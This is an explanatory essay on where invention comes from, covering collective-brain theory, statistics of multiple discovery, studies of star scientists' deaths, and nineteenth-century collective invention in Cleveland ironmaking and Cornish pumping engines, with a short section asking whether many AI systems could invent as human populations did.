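# Where invention comes from: population size, social interaction and outside pressure, and whether many AI minds could do the same

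## What does it mean to say that invention is collective?

Invention is the making of new tools, techniques and ideas. Scholars in economic history, anthropology and the sociology of science have disagreed for more than a century about where it comes from. Some attribute it to gifted individuals who work on a problem long enough to solve it. Others attribute it to populations, in which many people swap ideas, copy one another imperfectly and combine things that already exist. The dispute now has practical importance because companies can run very large numbers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems at once, and it is unclear whether those systems would invent things the way a large human population does.

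Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), who study how culture evolves, argue in *Innovation in the collective brain* that an innovation doesn't need a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't need a particular neuron. They quote and reject the psychologist Steven Pinker's 1997 claim that new things arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes them.

According to Muthukrishna and Henrich, at least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison's or Joseph Swan's version sold, though schoolchildren learn that one of those two men invented it. This weakens the idea of the lone genius, but individuals still matter, since somebody had to make the bulb that people wanted to buy. Most of the argument is about how much the individual and the group each contribute.

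### From the heroic inventor to the sociologists

The idea of the inventor as a national hero is fairly recent. MacLeod (2007), in *Heroes of Invention*, describes how Victorian Britain gave inventors monuments, biographies and honours after an earlier period of disparaging them. The great examples were James Watt, famous for the steam engine, and the railway engineer George Stephenson. Jarrige (2008), reviewing MacLeod's book in *Les inventeurs, héros déchus du progrès technique*, writes that the anonymous scientist later took the inventor's place.

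In the United States, social scientists were by then looking for causes of invention beyond the individual inventor. The sociologist Ernest Burgess (1916), in *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution*, argued that a group's knowledge, organisation and demands shape what individuals invent. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, identifies a small group of American writers in the 1920s and 1930s who reacted against the "transcendentalist" view that inventions come to a genius by inspiration. Two of them, William Ogburn and S. Colum Gilfillan, were sociologists, and Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, counts them among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically, before economists did.

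Ogburn granted that inventors are abler than most people, but he argued that inborn ability cannot explain why the number of inventions rises, because the spread of ability in a population can stay the same for a very long time while inventions multiply. The stock of existing techniques does change, and a larger stock gives people more to invent with. Nobody could build a steamboat before there were boats and steam engines, and once both existed, somebody was very likely to combine them. Ogburn loosely compared the resulting growth to compound interest. He also relied on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery.

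Gilfillan applied this thinking to ships. He held that important inventions grow "by petty accretions", and he asked why Americans remembered Robert Fulton as the inventor of the steamboat when so many others had worked on it. According to *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017), his explanation was that Fulton's boat, the Clermont, made a profit, which drew in other inventors, so progress was slow before Fulton and fast after him. Yet Gilfillan also called Fulton a most brilliant inventor and wrote that technical progress owes much to genius. Ballandonne attributes this inconsistency to Gilfillan's elitist and eugenicist outlook.

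The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw no contradiction between gradual causes and sudden effects. He wrote to Gilfillan in 1935 that electric charge accumulates continuously and discharges all at once as lightning. So a long collective build-up to an invention does not show that the last step was easy, or that anyone could have taken it.

### Cumulative culture and the collective brain

Ogburn's growing stock of techniques is close to what researchers now call cumulative culture, or knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, identifies the hallmark of cumulative culture as repeated modification that makes a tool or practice more complex or more efficient, and uses the common comparison to a ratchet.

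Counting is an example of collective invention. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, note that many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". A ten-year-old today can do long division because other people taught her number words, written digits, a symbol for zero and a method, not because she was born cleverer than an adult in one of those societies. She could not have worked out all of these things by herself in a lifetime.

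The collective brain is Muthukrishna and Henrich's term for a society seen as one network that produces and stores innovations. They name three sources of innovation, one of which is serendipity, or luck. Percy Spencer noticed that microwaves from a radar set had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, which led to the microwave oven. Luck helped people who could recognise it. When Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and it hardened instead of melting, he saw that this was useful because he already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

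Recombination puts existing elements together in a new way. Researchers have traced the parts of bicycles much as biologists trace family trees, and found that an ordinary bicycle combines components from many earlier designs. The light bulb developed through incremental improvement, with one maker after another changing it slightly.

Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they know of no systematic comparison of how much serendipity contributes. They also rely on chosen cases for recombination and improvement. Nobody can work out from a list of famous accidents what share of inventions came from planned work.

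In their theory, how fast a collective brain innovates depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and cultural variance. Sociality is how many people there are and how well connected they are. In a village of bakers, one who can watch fifty others is more likely to find a really good one to copy than one who can watch two. Transmission fidelity is how much survives the copying. A written recipe with weights loses less than one remembered in handfuls. Cultural variance is the variety in what people try. Most changes to the recipe make worse bread, but if everybody copies the best loaf, one improvement is enough to make everyone's bread better.

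An earlier model of Henrich's shows how the three fit together. Suppose that N learners all try to copy the most skilled person around. On average they fall short of that person's skill by an amount α, because copying loses information, and their results scatter around the average with a spread β. So N stands for sociality, a low α means high fidelity, and a high β means high variance. Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. With that curve, the best learner's skill differs from the original expert's, on average, by

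β ln N − α

Skill rises from one generation to the next if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. With α = 4 and β = 1, it takes about 55 learners to hold a skill steady. If the spread doubles to β = 2, eight are enough. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, so the thousandth learner adds far less than the tenth. Harder skills lose more in copying, so a population of a given size can keep up skills only to a certain level of difficulty.

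In this model, nobody sets out to invent anything, and improvement comes from copies that happen to turn out better than the original. Critics challenge this. *Not by transmission alone* objects that most research on cultural evolution has concentrated on transmission and selection, even though invention supplies the variety that selection works on. Muthukrishna and Henrich's own account also needs clever individuals. In their simulations, cumulative culture is more likely to begin among ancestors who were already good at learning alone. In a 2016 LSE press release, *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*, Muthukrishna said that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart", which seems to go further than the theory does.

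Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, argue that increasing sociality, fidelity or variety can harm innovation as well as help it. Bakers who all copy one another closely may end up making only one kind of loaf, while bakers with nothing in common may be unable to follow each other's recipes.

### Size, interaction, pressure and thinking time

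Sociality covers both the number of people and the contact between them, which makes it hard to tell which of the two leads to invention. The theory's three determinants also leave out two other possible causes, the troubles that push people to invent and the hours they spend thinking. The evidence is easier to judge if these four factors are kept separate.

Population size is the number of people who can invent and learn. Good evidence of its effect on invention would come from groups that differ in size but are otherwise alike, which are hard to find in history. Large cities produce more patents per person than small ones, but people in large cities also meet more, and more of them can specialise. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that a small-town doctor has to know many fields of medicine, while a doctor in New York can spend a career on one part of the kidney.

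Interaction means how much people see, copy and recombine one another's work. To isolate its effect, a researcher has to hold the number of people fixed and change the links between them. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe laboratory experiments of this kind, in which people learned to tie rock-climbing knots from either more or fewer members of the previous "generation" of participants.

Outside pressure means conditions that inventors do not choose and that make some problems urgent, such as prices, shortages, war, disease or competition. Burgess gave "social stimuli and demand" a chapter of their own, apart from a society's knowledge and organisation. Ogburn called the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention a half-truth, because people had always urgently wanted to keep their babies alive, but wanting this had not given them the medicine. Convincing evidence that outside pressure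 increases invention would be a burst of invention on one problem after a shock unrelated to the state of research, such as a blockade that cuts off a raw material, with no similar burst on comparable problems. A general rise in invention during a war would not be enough, because governments at war also hire more researchers and put them in the same buildings.

Thinking time is the hours one mind spends reasoning without new contact with other minds or new experiments. The cleanest way to test its effect would be to give some people more hours alone than others, with nothing new to read or try, and compare what they came up with.

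In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and learning bots produce virtual artefacts in a computer-based experiment, varying how participants could learn from each other and how the groups were structured. Human reasoning played an important role in the innovations, but groups still produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same amount of time. This is very direct evidence that contact adds something, but groups also had more total thinking time, since ten people working for an hour have ten hours of thought between them. Whether one person could catch up with ten hours alone remains a separate question, and it is the one that matters most for machines.

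### The argument about AI

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is usually a word or a piece of one. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes next-token prediction as the way all ChatGPT-like models work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the number of tokens in that reasoning is a rough measure of their thinking time. An agent is an AI model that acts in repeated steps with tools, such as running code or searching papers. A verifier is a procedure that reliably determines whether a result is correct or an improvement, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line.

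The collective view of invention then suggests an argument for doubting what large numbers of AI systems could do:

1. Human science and technology advanced mainly because many people interacted under outside pressure, and thinking time mattered much less.
2. A large number of AI minds would have mainly thinking time.
3. So a large number of AI minds need not reproduce the progress that large human populations made.

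Either premise can be false even if the other is true. The historical claim would be doubtful if invention was limited mainly by the hours that able people spent thinking. A larger population has more of those hours, so some of the apparent benefit of interaction may just come from more thinking. The claim could also be half right, if interaction mattered a great deal and pressure hardly at all.

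The claim about AI depends on how people set the systems up. A thousand copies of a model that never see each other's results have little beyond thinking time, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a single agent could stand entirely outside cumulative culture. But developers can connect the copies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that identical copies could share even the raw signals they learn from, which no two people can do. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe a lone model's reasoning as a kind of internal debate, though such a debate doesn't add another mind. Contact between agents doesn't guarantee progress either. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, found that scale, intelligence and creativity were not enough by themselves for knowledge to accumulate.

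Even if both premises are true, it does not follow that AI will invent little. Moving from the weaker conclusion, "need not", to "will not" requires assuming that machines can reach new knowledge only the way people did. But a system with a good verifier might try a hundred thousand answers to a problem and keep the one that passes, without colleagues or outside pressure.

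## How much do discoveries depend on individual minds?

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. The legal fight that followed cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. It is hard to believe that the world would have gone without telephones for long if Bell had died in 1875. Cases like this are the main reason to think that inventors are replaceable. If somebody else is always about to make the same discovery, an individual mind affects little beyond when the discovery happens and who gets the credit.

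### Lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries that more than one person made independently. The two sociologists had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly, 2010). In one example that Kelly quotes, six men claimed to have thought independently of running a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed, but they accepted that nobody could know an invention in advance.

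The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He thought that multiples are normal and that singletons, discoveries only one person makes, are the exception. Most people assume the reverse. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Many look like singletons because a scientist who hears that someone else has published usually drops the work, so the second discovery never happens. By contrast, the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries without having been able to read his.

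Merton still thought genius mattered. He found that 30 other scientists had between them also made 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. So he called a genius the equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists".

Merton was more careful about the inevitability of discoveries than people who cite him tend to be. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If, to avoid duplication, a funding agency paid only one team to work on a hard problem, the solution might stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

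All of this assumes that the people on the lists discovered the same thing, and often they didn't. Gray filed only a caveat in 1876, a notice that he was working on an invention he had not finished. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised the same problem in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which historians credit to about a dozen people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Kuhn read their work and concluded that no two of them had said the same thing. They had separate pieces of a theory that later scientists put together. With labels as broad as "energy conservation" or "the steamboat", almost anything can be counted as a multiple.

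One could reply that two discoveries only need to be alike enough to do the same job to count as a multiple. That seems right for light bulbs, since customers wanted light and didn't much care whose filament produced it. It is less convincing for theories. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but they used different notation, and British mathematicians who kept Newton's fell behind those on the Continent who used Leibniz's. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) suggests comparing individual theorems, where it is much easier to tell whether two people proved the same thing.

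Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get around case-by-case judgement by using citations. Their measure, the disruption index, is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ counts later papers that cite only the paper in question, Nⱼ those that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ those that cite only its references. The researchers took 12,564 highly cited papers with D above 0.2 and counted those that shared the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries, reasoning that each had replaced the same older work. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and that Merton was right about inevitability.

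But two papers can replace the same older work without being independent. In one of their own examples, they treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix structure of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data. The index can also miss simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that if one of two twin papers cites the other, later papers that cite both make the citing paper look like a follow-up.

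### Chance and inevitability

Even if every case on the lists is genuine, that would not show that the discoveries were inevitable, because luck alone produces many multiples. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some men get an apple to themselves, and others find another hand already on it.

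Each man misses a particular apple with probability 999/1000. The chance that all thousand men miss it is that number multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 0.37. So about 37% of the apples stay on the tree even though there was a man for every apple. The general formula is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that exactly k people make a discovery when the average number of discoverers is μ:

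P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three. The table compares these predictions, for a thousand possible discoveries, with the 264 multiples Merton counted.

| Independent discoverers | Expected number, μ = 1 | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
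| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In the orchard, men pick 632 of the 1,000 apples, and two or more men reach for 264 (42%) of those. A historian who studied only the picked apples would see many multiples and might well conclude that somebody was bound to pick each apple, even though 368 were left unpicked.

If discoveries were nearly inevitable, each with a 99% chance of being made, the average number of discoverers in a Poisson model would be about 4.6. Four or five people would then make the same discovery more often than two would. Merton's list has ten times as many doubles as quadruples. In the model, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, where μ is the average number of discoverers, so his 51 triples and 179 doubles imply an average of about 0.85. At that average, roughly 43% of possible discoveries would be missed.

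The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested Price's idea in more detail. *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own publications, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He inferred that a large share of attempts at discovery fail completely, and that luck matters so much that neither the great-genius theory nor social determinism holds up. In a further study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance was the best-supported explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

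This is a good argument against inferring inevitability from a list, but weaker evidence that 37% or 43% of discoveries are never made. Nobody can count missed discoveries, so the model estimates the top row of the table from the pattern in the rows below it. A different process could produce the same doubles and triples with a different number of missed discoveries.

The bottom row is a problem for the model as well, because Merton had 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers and the model predicts about one. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in his data, in Simonton's, in a database of protein structures and in their own citation data, and they reject the Poisson model for that reason. The likely explanation is that some apples are easier to reach than others. Suppose an average of 1.9 people reach for each apple in one half of the crop, and 0.1 for each apple in the other half.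 The overall average is still one, but people pick about 85% of the first half and only about 10% of the second. Some discoveries can therefore be close to inevitable while others depend on one person happening to look, and the total number missed rises to about 527 in a thousand.

Measurements also suggest that few discoveries are made independently by more than one person. The economist Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous multiple discoveries show only that such discoveries are possible, since nobody drew the lists from a complete survey of ideas. Structural biology comes close to having such a survey, because researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a shared database before they publish. About 2.9% of proteins in that field had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar figure, around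 2.5% per project. The rate seems to be far lower for American patents, about 0.02%.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher gave up on an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 or 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that it will still be unpublished after twenty years. He expects the yearly chance to be higher for important ideas, and the protein data support this, since many more teams work on proteins that look more important in advance. At 10% a year, the chance that an idea is still unpublished after twenty years drops to 12%.

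This helps make sense of much stronger claims, such as the legal scholar Lemley's in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies are invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. His claim covers significant technologies, which are the ones many people were trying to build. The discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody could have guessed beforehand.

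Discoveries can also go unrepeated for decades when two groups of researchers have little contact. Clancy's example is Soviet and American mathematics during the Cold War. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics in Moscow. American mathematicians had no comparable pair, and they did much less in those areas than the size of their community would suggest.

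### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A more direct way to measure how much a person matters is to see what happens without them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similarly eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

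A drop of that size is modest for any one collaborator, but it adds up because a star has many. The drop depended more on whether collaborators and the star worked on similar ideas than on whether they worked in the same place, so it is harder to attribute the whole effect to grief or the loss of a powerful friend nearby. The collaborators seem to have lost something the star knew or was good at thinking of.

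*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. As in the earlier study, the star's collaborators published less in the field after the death. But scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more in it, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These newcomers also drew on different earlier research. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive and leading the field.

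These scientists were hard to replace in their own line of work, and some also held their fields back. Both effects count against the view that individuals make no difference. But the fields did well after losing them, which counts equally against the heroic view.

Neither study can show whether other people made the discoveries that the dead scientists would have made. A field can publish as many good papers as before and still be missing one idea. The life sciences are also large, with plenty of people ready to fill a gap. Co-author data are of little use for studying someone like Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly alone for years.

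### Improvement without understanding

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. They gave people a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Two things determine the speed. Weights close to the centre make the wheel easier to turn, and weights placed unevenly can give it a better start.

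The participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, to test whether they understood why some arrangements worked. The wheels got faster along the chain because people kept what worked and changed it a little, but the participants' understanding did not improve.

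In a second version, participants could also write a theory for the next person. This didn't improve understanding overall either. Many of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two causes, and people who inherited a theory about one cause tended to explore that cause and neglect the other.

Group-size experiments vary how many people someone can learn from, but in this experiment each person learned from only one predecessor, so the improvement came from passing results along. The result is striking, though the task was very well suited to producing it. The track gave every participant an exact speed within seconds, so they could tell a good wheel from a bad one without a theory. Most scientific problems don't provide such quick, exact feedback. The fifth person in each chain could also build on twenty earlier attempts, and it would be useful to know how well one person would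 have done with all twenty-five.

In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud (2020) object to the wider theory. They argue that technology accumulates because people can reason about how physical objects work, and that researchers have credited social learning too much. On their view, seeing someone else's tool helps largely because the observer can work out what its parts do. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the wheel experiment. The wheels again improved along the chain, but this time participants' understanding improved too.

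The two results conflict, so it is unclear how often people improve things without understanding why the changes work. The original experiment only had to show that this can happen, and the second result doesn't refute that. But the second result does make it risky to assume that whenever a craft improved over generations, the people improving it didn't understand why.

Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond social learning* that producing new techniques matters as much for cumulative culture as preserving old ones. People use their intelligence to pick changes that are more likely to work than random ones, so a population of better reasoners produces better variants for selection to act on. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which bumblebees learned to get food by pulling a string. Once one bee knew the technique, it spread to most of the colony's foragers, but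 almost no bee could work it out alone.

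## Why did competing firms share their inventions?

In several nineteenth-century industries, competing firms told each other how they had designed their newest equipment and how well it ran. In *Collective invention*, the economic historian Allen (1983) gave that name to technical progress made through such open sharing. Participants in the wheel experiment passed on their results because the researchers had set it up that way, but these firms had an obvious reason not to share, since rivals who copied a better machine could undercut them. Economists have usually assumed that rivals will do this, so inventors need patents or secrecy to make any money.

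### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

Allen's case was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. A blast furnace is a tall tower where workers tip iron ore and coke, a fuel made by baking coal, into the top, and engines blow air in near the bottom. Nuvolari recounts in *Collective Inventions* that the ironmasters increased the height of their furnaces from 50 feet to 80 over this period, and the temperature of the air from 600°F to 1,400°F. A taller furnace gives the rising gases more time to warm the ore on its way down. With hotter air, less coke has to burn inside the furnace, and the ironmasters could heat the air cheaply with the furnace's own waste gas.

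Firms improved their furnaces in small steps. A firm that needed a new furnace would build one a little taller or hotter than the best in the district. If it used less coke, the firm shared the figures at a meeting of an engineering society, in a technical journal or in conversation, and other ironmasters could visit. The next firm to build would start from that design and make its own furnace slightly taller or hotter again. Firms didn't normally patent these changes.

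A Staffordshire ironmaster who toured the district described the savings in a letter printed in Scientific American's *English Improvements in Smelting Iron Ores* in 1869. Six years earlier, a ton of iron had taken between 1.5 and 1.8 tons of coke. By the time of his visit, furnaces averaged between 0.8 and 1.4 tons. He couldn't tell which change had saved the fuel, because the furnaces had become taller, wider and hotter at the same time. His best clue came from Shropshire, where a Mr Horton had raised four furnaces by twenty feet without widening them or heating the air, and saved about a third of a ton of coke per ton of iron.

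No firm could have run this series of experiments alone. The firms had no research budgets, so they tried a new design only when they needed a new furnace anyway, and they had no theory to predict how it would perform. Nuvolari notes in *Open source software development* that some ironmasters took the risk of an untried design while others paid for a copy of a safe one. Suppose twenty firms each build a furnace every ten years. A firm that learns only from its own furnaces sees one result a decade, but if all twenty publish, it sees an average of two a year while still paying only for its own.

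Cleveland's iron output grew from 275,000 tons in 1854 (9% of the British total) to 2 million tons in 1873 (30%). The French ironmaster Eugène Schneider credited the district's openness. He told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that secretive districts seldom advanced quickly, while ironmasters around Middlesbrough, in Cleveland, told any visitor what worked. But Cleveland also had very cheap ore. The Staffordshire visitor reported that ironstone cost at most 5s 6d a ton there, compared with 17 or 18 shillings at home. The district would probably have grown fast even if its owners had kept their secrets, so the coke figures are better evidence for Allen's argument than the growth in output.

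### Pumping engines in Cornwall

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall flooded, and their owners used steam engines to pump them dry. Coal was expensive because ships had to bring it from Wales (Allen later argued that the prices of coal and labour explain much of British invention in this period). Engineers therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the work it did for a given amount of coal:

duty = (pounds of water × feet raised) / bushels of coal

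A bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds. The last column of the table shows what each duty would mean in a mine 600 feet deep.

| Engine | Duty, in millions | Tons of water raised 600 feet per bushel |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine as improved in the 1770s | 7 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| Watt's early engines | 18 | 13 |
| Watt's later engines | 26 | 19 |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1821 | 28 | 21 |
| Average Cornish engine by 1844 | over 50 | over 37 |
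| Best Cornish engines by 1844 | over 100 | over 74 |

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted coal because it heated and cooled the same cylinder at every stroke. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a chamber where the steam could cool while the cylinder stayed hot. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, and charged each mine a third of the money it saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine.

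The mine owners came to resent these payments, and local engineers resented Watt's patent because it was so broad that they could hardly improve on the Newcomen engine without infringing it. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but it worked much better with a separate condenser, which he had no right to use. Boulton and Watt won a court case against other engine builders in 1799, and the owners of Hornblower's engines then agreed to pay them royalties too.

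Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, concludes that the patent did a lot of harm to progress in steam engines, and Hornblower's difficulties support this. But removing the patent was not enough to get people improving engines again. After it expired in 1800, the mine owners were content to be free of the royalties and neglected their engines for about ten years.

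In 1811 a group of mine captains, as Cornish mine managers were called, began publishing a monthly report on each engine's performance. A respected captain, Joel Lean, compiled it, and it became *Lean's Engine Reporter*. The captains wanted to find the best designs quickly and to make the engineers compete. In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure steam engine at the Wheal Prosper mine. He didn't patent it, and it became the basic design for engines in Cornwall. The engineer William Pole, who published the 1844 figures in the table, found it hard to tell who had made which improvement because there were so many small ones.

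Nuvolari attributes the rise in duty to the reports, which may well have caused much of it, but high-pressure steam arrived at almost the same time. Copper output also grew by more than 70% between the 1810s and the 1830s, which gave engineers more work and more engines to learn from. The case therefore doesn't isolate the effect of more contact among the same number of people.

The choice of cylinder size is better evidence of what the reports added. In 1839 Lean's sons used the accumulated figures to work out the average duty of engines of each size. Duty rose with cylinder width up to about 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims recommended 85 inches, and advised any mine that needed more power to install two engines instead of a bigger one. A mine with one or two engines could not have discovered this from its own engines, and there was no theory to calculate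 it from.

It took a common measure to make engines at different mines comparable. The reports also had to include the disappointing engines, since without the oversized ones that performed badly nobody would have known where to stop. And many engineers had to be trying different things at the same time. A few kept building two-cylinder engines after most had settled on one cylinder, which Nuvolari thinks made it less likely that the whole county would get stuck with a mediocre design. (A shared log of scores plays a similar part in some recent experiments with AI agents.)

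The system depended on engineers trusting the figures. William West, one of the busiest engineers in Cornwall, complained in the 1840s that the *Reporter* underrated his engines. In 1847 he began reporting them in a rival publication instead, which lasted eleven years, and several other engineers joined him. Rivalry gave engineers a reason to improve their engines, but also to exaggerate or dispute the results. The *Reporter* also left out important details such as steam pressure, so engineers still had to visit and write to each other.

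### Why sharing could pay

Investors in Cornish mines usually held shares in several, so they gained when an improvement at one mine spread to the others. In Cleveland, many ironmasters also owned ore mines or mining rights, and more efficient furnaces anywhere in the district made their ore more valuable.

The engineers in both places were independent consultants hired for one job at a time, so good published results helped them get the next one. John Taylor, a leading Cornish mine owner, wrote in 1830 that nobody since Boulton and Watt had made money by improving the county's engines, and that the engineers should at least get the credit. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway. *Collective invention* (2004), a summary of Allen's paper, notes that many consultants and poorly paid workers knew how a new furnace worked, and that most of the improvements were too small to patent.

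Attempts to copy the Cornish system elsewhere suggest that these incentives mattered. People proposed similar reports for the textile districts, but no one produced them. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855, took the *Reporter* as its model but attracted only a small share of steam users, even though it identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named. A Manchester mill owner presumably had less to gain from a neighbour's better boiler than a Cornish investor did.

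None of this explains why sharing didn't wipe out the profits from a new technology. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, argue that it doesn't as long as an older, more expensive technology is still supplying part of the market. Let c₀ be the running cost per unit with the old technology, c₁ the running cost with the new one, and r the cost of capital per unit. If the market still needs the old producers, the price can't fall below c₀, because they would stop producing. A firm with the new technology then makes a profit per unit of at least

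c₀ − c₁ − r

Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 cents to weave by hand, while a power loom costs 5 cents a yard to run and 1 cent in capital. As long as hand weavers stay in business, cloth sells for 10 cents and the mill makes 4 cents a yard. If the mill finds a way to cut the running cost to 4 cents, its profit rises to 5 cents. It can tell a rival how and still make 5 cents, provided that the rival can't expand quickly enough to drive out the hand weavers. The rival may also have something to offer in return.

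Once power looms can supply the whole market, competition among the mills pushes the price of cloth down towards their costs. Sharing an improvement then lowers the price a mill gets for its cloth. In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, a patent on the improvement becomes more than four times as valuable at that point.

The argument holds only if something stops the new technology from taking over at once. For American looms and steel mills, that obstacle was a shortage of people who knew how to build and run them. One historian estimated that only three or four men in the United States could build and operate a plant for the Bessemer process, a fast way of making steel by blowing air through molten iron.

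### When the sharing stopped

American power weaving follows the model closely. In 1817 William Gilmour, a mechanic who had worked in Scotland, got a new loom running at a New England mill. He didn't patent it, and he let another mechanic have the drawings for $10. The Boston Manufacturing Company did patent its loom, but it earned a single payment of $15 from a licence and more than $200 a year from a loom in its own mill. After a few years it largely stopped selling licences. A yard of coarse cloth took about 40 minutes of labour to weave on a handloom and, by 1835, about 8 on a power loom. By then power looms had driven out handlooms and British imports of coarse cloth. From about 1833 inventors took out many more loom patents, and they patented all the significant weaving inventions of the 1840s and 1850s.

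In the steel industry, patents and sharing coexisted. American owners of conflicting patents on the Bessemer process pooled them in 1866 and sold licences for a modest fee. A licensee received plans for a plant, could send two people to train at the pool's works in Troy, New York, and had to open its own plant to the pool. Between 1867 and 1877, the gap between the price of steel rails and the price of the pig iron that went into them fell by 78%. In 1877, when American Bessemer steel had 57% of the rail market, the pool stopped looking for new members and tried to keep other firms out.

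Meyer, in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, dates the open period in American steel from 1866 to 1885, so it may not have ended so abruptly. His other case is the early personal computer, between 1975 and 1985. He describes a common pattern in which an invention or a change in the law gets hobbyists and new firms experimenting and comparing results. Their network disappears if the successful firms start keeping their research secret.

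Cornwall fits the model less well. Its engines never became dominant in the world's mines. Cheaper copper from elsewhere reduced the county's share of world output from about two thirds in the 1820s to 3% in the 1870s, which left less and less reason to improve the engines. *Historical look at Open Innovation* (2012) describes a different ending in aviation, quoting Bessen and Nuvolari's view that aggressive patenting ended a period of extensive sharing.

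### How common was collective invention?

Allen suggested that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions under nineteenth-century conditions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr disagreed. He counted three reasonably well-documented cases (Cleveland, Cornwall, and the English clock and instrument makers). He thought such arrangements needed special circumstances and tended not to last.

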